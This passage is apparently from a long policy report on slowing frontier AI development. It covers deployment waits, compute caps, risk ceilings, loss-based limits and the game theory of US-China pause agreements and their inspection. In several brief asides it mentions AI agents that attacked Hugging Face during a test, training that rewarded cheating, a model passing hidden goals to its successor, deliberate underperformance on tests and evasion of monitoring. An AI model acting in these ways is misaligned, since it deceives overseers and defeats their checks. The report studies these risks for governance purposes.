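The wait is one of five parts of the law that Amodei outlines. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company who have roughly an employee's access, and it would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability before safety has improved to match. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not by itself shield a company from liability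 for harm.

Amodei said Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The table shows its results beside the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

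| Restraint | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The waits have so little effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and new models arrive steadily, a model that is 14 days behind has a time horizon 9% shorter than the newest one. At 60 days behind, it is about a third shorter, and at nine months, more than four fifths shorter. The nine-month rule is therefore much stricter than either of Amodei's. A six-week delay to pretraining has even less effect than the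 waits because all other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this effect is slightly too low.

Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near a cliff. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

A waiting rule also needs careful definitions. If it covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could get around it by making a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone. The company might also put an unfinished model to work before the waiting period began. Auditors would have to review what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as capability research, which is the judgement that compulsory publication was supposed to avoid. And waiting does not make a model safe to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which a rule about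 research might well have allowed.

A cap on research compute takes effect immediately, while a deployment lag matters more as AI does more of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore recommends combining the two if politics allows. If only one is possible, the post rates the cap as equal to the lag or slightly better.

### Speed limits in company policies

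Companies could also limit the pace of improvement directly. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, suggests that each company work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. Tests frequent enough for today's pace may come too late if the pace triples, and employees may not have time to report that the company is breaking its own rules. A public limit might also reassure rivals who would otherwise speed up out of fear.

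The promise has wide exceptions. A company could exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or it could adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Most companies probably think they are more cautious than their rivals, so someone outside the company would need to decide whether the first exception applied.

Davidson also proposes a more definite trigger, based on how quickly the company reduces the compute it needs to reach a given capability. Suppose this requirement normally halves each year, so that three years of progress reduce it eightfold. If the company achieves an eightfold reduction in 18 months and AI is plausibly responsible, it should pause unless it already has strong protections. These include security that can keep out foreign governments and monitoring that can stop models from corrupting the research. If AI is very likely the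 cause, halving the requirement in six months is enough to trigger the pause.

Anthropic may already have crossed this line, since METR found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The comparison is rough, because Davidson measures software progress against the pace of 2020 to 2023, while METR looked at capability as a whole. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic would probably have had to show that its protections were adequate or stop, but at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, the trigger would not apply.

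### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk rather than speed. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would each estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to accept. It notes that the FAA allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the FAA's limit, and the disaster would be much worse.

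Under a risk ceiling, companies get credit for precautions that don't count under other limits, such as a compute cap. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its hidden goals on to its successor. Slowing down might help a little, but taking that model out of use would help more. The company could also lower its risk estimate by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read.

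The estimate, however, is easy to dispute, because nobody can observe a 1% chance of a takeover the way auditors can count a company's chips. Companies will press the assessors to lower it, and a government could press them to raise it for a company it disliked. As Gan's model shows, a company can also stay under a monthly ceiling for years and still run a high total risk.

In August the AI Futures Project thought the ideal system would rely on assessments of the chance of a takeover, if assessors could do them well. By December it opposed relying on them for now, and Lifland preferred caps on research compute to Amodei's plan for blocking models at capability thresholds. Compute caps seem right for a government that has to act soon, because it could start counting chips long before anyone agreed on how to estimate the chance of a takeover.

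### Does slowing compute slow capability?

Limits on compute slow capability growth only if capability depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model with this dependence, in which METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

The ratio of time-horizon growth to training-compute growth has not stayed fixed. Training compute has grown by about 0.7 OOM a year since 2020. On METR's older trend, the time horizon grew by 0.52 OOM a year, or 0.74 OOM for each OOM of training compute. Since 2024 it has grown by 1 OOM a year, or 1.43 OOM for each OOM of compute. If a regulator limited training compute alone to growth of 0.2 OOM a year, the time horizon would double about every two years at the older ratio, but every year at the newer one.

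These ratios are rough because training runs use only part of all research compute. Judging by them, slowing compute growth would still slow AI, but a regulator would have to keep recalculating by how much. The link between compute and AI progress may weaken further if AI systems find better methods without needing more chips, as in the software explosion Forethought describes. A cap on all research compute handles this better than a cap on each training run, since AI systems doing research also need chips, both to run and for their experiments.

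### Test scores

A regulator could avoid the problem of changing ratios by measuring capability itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, so people can compare models over several years even as they outgrow the older tests. The AI Futures Project would use such a score to adjust the compute shares, tightening them if capability still rose too fast. The project would prefer a score that concentrated on dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research, and included tests that companies had not seen.

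Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on tests. An auditor could briefly train a suspect model on the same kind of task and see whether a hidden ability appeared. The auditor could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. But tests can measure a model only after it exists, so they are better for deciding when to tighten a limit than for preventing a dangerous training run.

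The regulator also has to decide whose scores to track. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that, on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic had been behind, and its speedup let it catch up and take the lead. A rule based only on the best score in the industry would have registered OpenAI's speedup but might have missed Anthropic's until Anthropic was in front.

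nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's speedup was simply the same improvement in training arriving later, and not the result of AI helping with research. A capability index cannot settle this, because it shows how fast models improve but not why.

### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the model gave a probability of pᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

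loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate METR measured for 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier one.

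Pachocki sees most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Loss also falls when a company finds a more efficient method, even if it uses no more chips. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought loss was a much better guide than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing.

Companies' losses are difficult to compare because they are measured on different text, which each company splits into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so that −ln pᵢ adds up to 800 for both. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that divides both totals by the same token count. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily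 create one set of text for all the companies.

Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model always ranks the right word first, with a probability of 55%. Its loss is 0.60. A second model gives the right word a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 1% in the tenth. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, even though it makes more mistakes.

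### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most important is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

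Loss can miss substantial gains in capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the approximate losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
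|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss a strange choice of training data or an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. Auditors would need to read the training code, and perhaps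 train the model a little further to reveal what it could do.

The last objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's training had similarly rewarded some cheating before the Hugging Face attack. A limit on loss could therefore make AI more dangerous if it moved work into a riskier kind of training without slowing AI progress much.

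Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Kaplan would also measure the model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would close the largest gap left by measuring loss alone, but they are harder to measure than loss.

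Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss if an independent body enforced it, because companies could add rules for later training once they had a common standard. They worry that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn today's models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect unused pretraining methods to accumulate under the limit. A cap on research compute would cover more of this work, since reinforcement learning and the search for new methods both use chips.

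## Can a speed limit hold among rivals?

A limit on research compute or any other measure slows only the companies and countries that obey it. A company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier while its competitors build the same dangerous systems a few months later. The July open letter mentions this pressure on both companies and countries.

A speed limit would be easier to maintain among American companies than between the United States and China, because Congress could bind all the companies with one law. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about domestic regulation for this reason. No institution has the same power over both countries, so they would have to agree on a limit, or one would have to force the other to accept it.

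### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In July, Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks AI development may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma.

He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. Someone who is sure the rival will race should therefore race too. But if both countries go slowly, the risk is only 10%, and racing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points to it. Let a world that your country leads be worth 1 and a world with more evenly shared power be worth s. Going slowly is then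 better if

0.9 × s > 0.5,

which holds for any s above about 0.56.

When rivals would each keep to a speed limit if the others did, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt. Each hunter will help catch a stag if the others do, but will otherwise settle for a hare. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other. If American officials assume that China will race, they will race too, and China will have good reason to do the same. The limit also fails if one leader doesn't believe AI is dangerous, since that leader wouldn't want an agreement and would race anyway.

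### Spending a lead

Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without letting anyone overtake it, or it can drop out of the race, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but the companies that keep racing are as dangerous as before. Burning a lead avoids this problem only while the lead lasts.

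The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a halt would leave them with less to copy.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, explains why catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. Suppose a follower is 120 points behind and gains 20 points a month, which puts it six months behind. Its own research supplies 4 of those points, and copying supplies the other 16, or about 13% of the gap. If the leader stops, the follower copies less each month because there is less left to copy. After six months it is still 37 points behind, and it takes about 12 months to draw level. In general, if copying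 contributes u times as much as the follower's own research when the leader stops, catching up takes

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead. In the example u is 4, which doubles the time. Gan's full model has copying supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan chose values that reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model cannot confirm them.

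A year would be useful, and the AI Futures Project gives other reasons to slow down without waiting for China. China might follow, since it also wants AI to be safe, and the experience could help set up a later treaty. If China came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again. These companies also can't yet keep foreign spies out, so if they race to superhuman AI now, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while they improve security could leave them with a larger lead when it matters most.

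### What happens if the rival keeps racing

Gan extends the takeoff model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to a leader and a follower, either of which can cause a catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind, learns about safety half as fast and never slows down. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under different rules for the leader.

| Leader's policy | Total risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total risk if both countries finish |
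|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

(Rounding explains why some rows don't add up exactly.)

The "Total risk" column assumes that all danger ends once either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. Under that assumption, a pause that uses up the whole lead looks very good. If the follower instead continues to the same level, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. The case for slowing alone therefore depends heavily on what the leader can do for the rest of the world after it finishes.

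The risk left by a pause also depends on whether the follower learns from the leader's safety work. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause leaves a risk of 47% even when both countries finish. A leader that slows down should probably publish its safety research so that others, including its rivals, can use it.

With a rival, the monthly ceiling and the rule about older models both make the world more dangerous than an unrestrained race. Without one, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when its systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so the world has two sets of very dangerous systems for longer. A limit on the share of compute for capability research spreads the delay more evenly and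 works better.

This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which suggested both of the rules that backfire and wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when a racing rival can do the most harm. It is a good reason to be careful with such rules until China accepts something similar. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, which would slow the leader much less than a long lag would.

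A leader can also slow down too much. If it puts 0.5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Governments can give the leader more time to slow down by holding the follower back. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader extends its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the risk falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends the catch-up time to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their lead in compute over China. Keeping it would help them slow down safely, but may also make China less willing to cooperate.

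### An agreement with a clock

If both countries pause for a year, the risk in Gan's model is 27%, barely lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But an agreement lets the pause last longer without either country falling behind. The risk falls to 7% after a two-year joint pause and 2.3% after three years. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. If both countries go on to finish, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%.

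Each country would have to trust the other not to continue in secret. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a convention that banned such weapons. The convention had no effective inspections.

Gan asks how long a country has to catch a rival that cheats on a pause. If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier, and the leader can respond at any time before then. The gap between the two countries looks the same to inspectors throughout the pause, but both countries keep adding compute. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 begins from the same capability with far more chips, so it needs only 5.74 months.

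To work out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each outcome a value to each country. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. Over a window of w months, they fail to catch a cheat with probability e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in an open race, so cheating doesn't pay if

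2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw),

which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more inspection. But inspection costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond, in months | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections | Does it beat a race, worth 1.0? |
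|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

### What moves the date

The date depends on several things that negotiators could influence, and on some that they probably couldn't.

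| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
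| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable without making cheating more attractive. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but does all its own research, so it could catch up in 4.4 months. If China gets close to the United States in compute, a treaty won't start unless inspections become much cheaper.

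The time to respond shrinks because compute grows. It would stop shrinking if both countries also stopped adding chips, which is another reason to limit chip production along with research.

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of inspection, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. On the first day of the example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much inspection, which neither country would pay for at the cost Gan assumed.

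The model may also make cheating look too attractive. A follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still completes its takeoff first if it restarts on schedule after three years. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it for military advantage.

In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races secretly. If that country's leaders thought the chance was above 34%, they would value cheating less than keeping the agreement, and no inspectors would be necessary. The situation would then be Carlsmith's stag hunt. Persuading governments that the danger is real might therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

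A very high risk of catastrophe can also undermine an agreement. In one version of Gan's model, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believe this, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting rather than race. The rival knows this, so the risk of getting caught does not deter it. In this version, the agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

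### The five-year pause in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, needs an agreement that lasts much longer. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies may train models only in audited data centres and must make their research transparent.

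Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Gan's numbers do not apply directly to Plan A, because Gan's pause begins with much weaker systems. But Plan A would face the same problem, and its agreement would need cheap inspections, fast responses or slower growth in compute to survive until 2040.

Secret projects could also catch up by finding better methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Both periods are shorter than Plan A's pause. Progress might be slower because a secret project would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI could speed up its research.

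Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could use chip controls to prevent the most dangerous projects for at least a few years. He is much more doubtful about pauses lasting decades, because small research teams are far harder to find than data centres.

An agreement also needs a way to decide when a new system is safe enough to build. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, but an international inspector might pass them to a rival government. Plan A largely avoids this by having everyone publish their AI research, which also makes cheating easier to detect. But the leading country would give away its advantage in methods, and Gan finds that agreements between more equal rivals end sooner. If the two countries were equal in capability and compute, and a 12-month lead were enough to win, the agreement would hold until month 12.4.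 Publishing everything would therefore be worthwhile only if it made inspections much cheaper.

Preparation would make any such treaty easier. The AI Futures Project warns that governments forced to act suddenly might need to switch off most of their AI chips. With more time, engineers could modify data centres so they can run existing models but not train new ones. Carlsmith mentions the harsher safeguard of building the approved data centres in places that are easy to attack if the agreement breaks down.

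Plan A puts the treaty before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since written that it may be better to start with domestic rules and expand them later. That seems more practical because the US government can begin without China's agreement, as long as it avoids rules that backfire when a rival is racing.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei also starts at home. In September he proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

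1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

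Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company can report a problem but can't make the company stop. They would not be enough on their own, but they would still be useful because no pacing agreement can work unless somebody can check it.

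For the third step, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

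Like a cap on missiles, a common speed limit could leave each country's relative position unchanged. But inspectors would find it harder to verify than a missile count, because a country could break the limit with better methods and hidden chips.

### Support from companies, resistance from governments

Other companies responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a signer's comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

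Companies give up much less by agreeing to evaluators than by agreeing to a growth rate. Their early statements showed they wanted someone to slow the race, but none of them committed to a particular speed.

Governments were less welcoming. President Trump pushed back against a slowdown, and ABC News notes that the White House did not want to lose the American edge over China. China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's suspicion is easy to understand, because just after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy called on the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

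Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises an earlier version of Amodei's plan, which started with democracies and left wider participation as a long-term hope. It argues that the rules have to be global from the beginning because a biological weapon or an AI beyond human control would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Gan's results for a rival that finishes its own takeoff support this worry. But a coalition could agree on standards and learn to inspect data centres while it negotiated with China, and waiting for every country to join could leave everyone without rules.

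### Competition law

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. Amodei likewise says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

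Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. They have a point, because each company can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay its own models without an exemption. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to work on safety.

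If rivals agreed on a shared limit on capability growth, they would be deciding together how quickly to improve their products. It would be better for a government to set that limit. The companies would then not need a private agreement, and the public would have some protection if the companies tried to use safety as an excuse to raise prices or keep out competitors.

### Who gains from the rules?

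Many critics think Anthropic wants rules mainly because they would hurt its rivals. In August, the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to get strict rules that only it could easily follow (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). After the September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugmakers could never enter the market.

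Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that it was not strong enough to make him delay taking Anthropic public. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they do not show that every rule would favour it. If each company could improve its models by the same percentage a year, the leader would stay ahead. If all companies faced the same ceiling, the leader would reach it first and the others could catch up. A testing requirement with a high fixed cost would be hardest on small companies, unless it applied only to the most capable models. Lawmakers can therefore answer much of this objection by choosing the type of limit carefully and checking who benefits.

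### The power to say stop

The power that enforcement requires is harder to limit. Carlsmith is not very worried about an ordinary domestic regulator, because it could stop an AI project without controlling powerful AI itself, just as the FAA can ground planes without building any. But no neutral body of this kind exists between countries. Governments might merge their projects into one, or a single country might use overwhelming military power to enforce the limit on everyone else. Either could leave a small group in control of the most powerful AI in the world.

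A search for secret research could be dangerous too. Inspectors can find large data centres without watching most people, but governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary" to be confident that nobody was working on better algorithms. This is a strong argument for focusing limits on chips, even if some secret research escapes them and the limits can't last as long as a result.

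Carlsmith also criticises AI safety advocates for dismissing the chance that restraint could help an authoritarian country gain lasting dominance. He is equally critical of people who oppose restraint in all circumstances. He writes that if they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, their plan in that situation is to die. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins the race. He therefore favours starting now to build the means to slow down, while accepting that a particular agreement could do more harm than good.

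Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly set the pace. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratories and national governments. This is an attractive answer to the complaint that companies are choosing the pace for everyone, but governments would still have to inspect the data centres and stop anyone who went faster than the assembly allowed.
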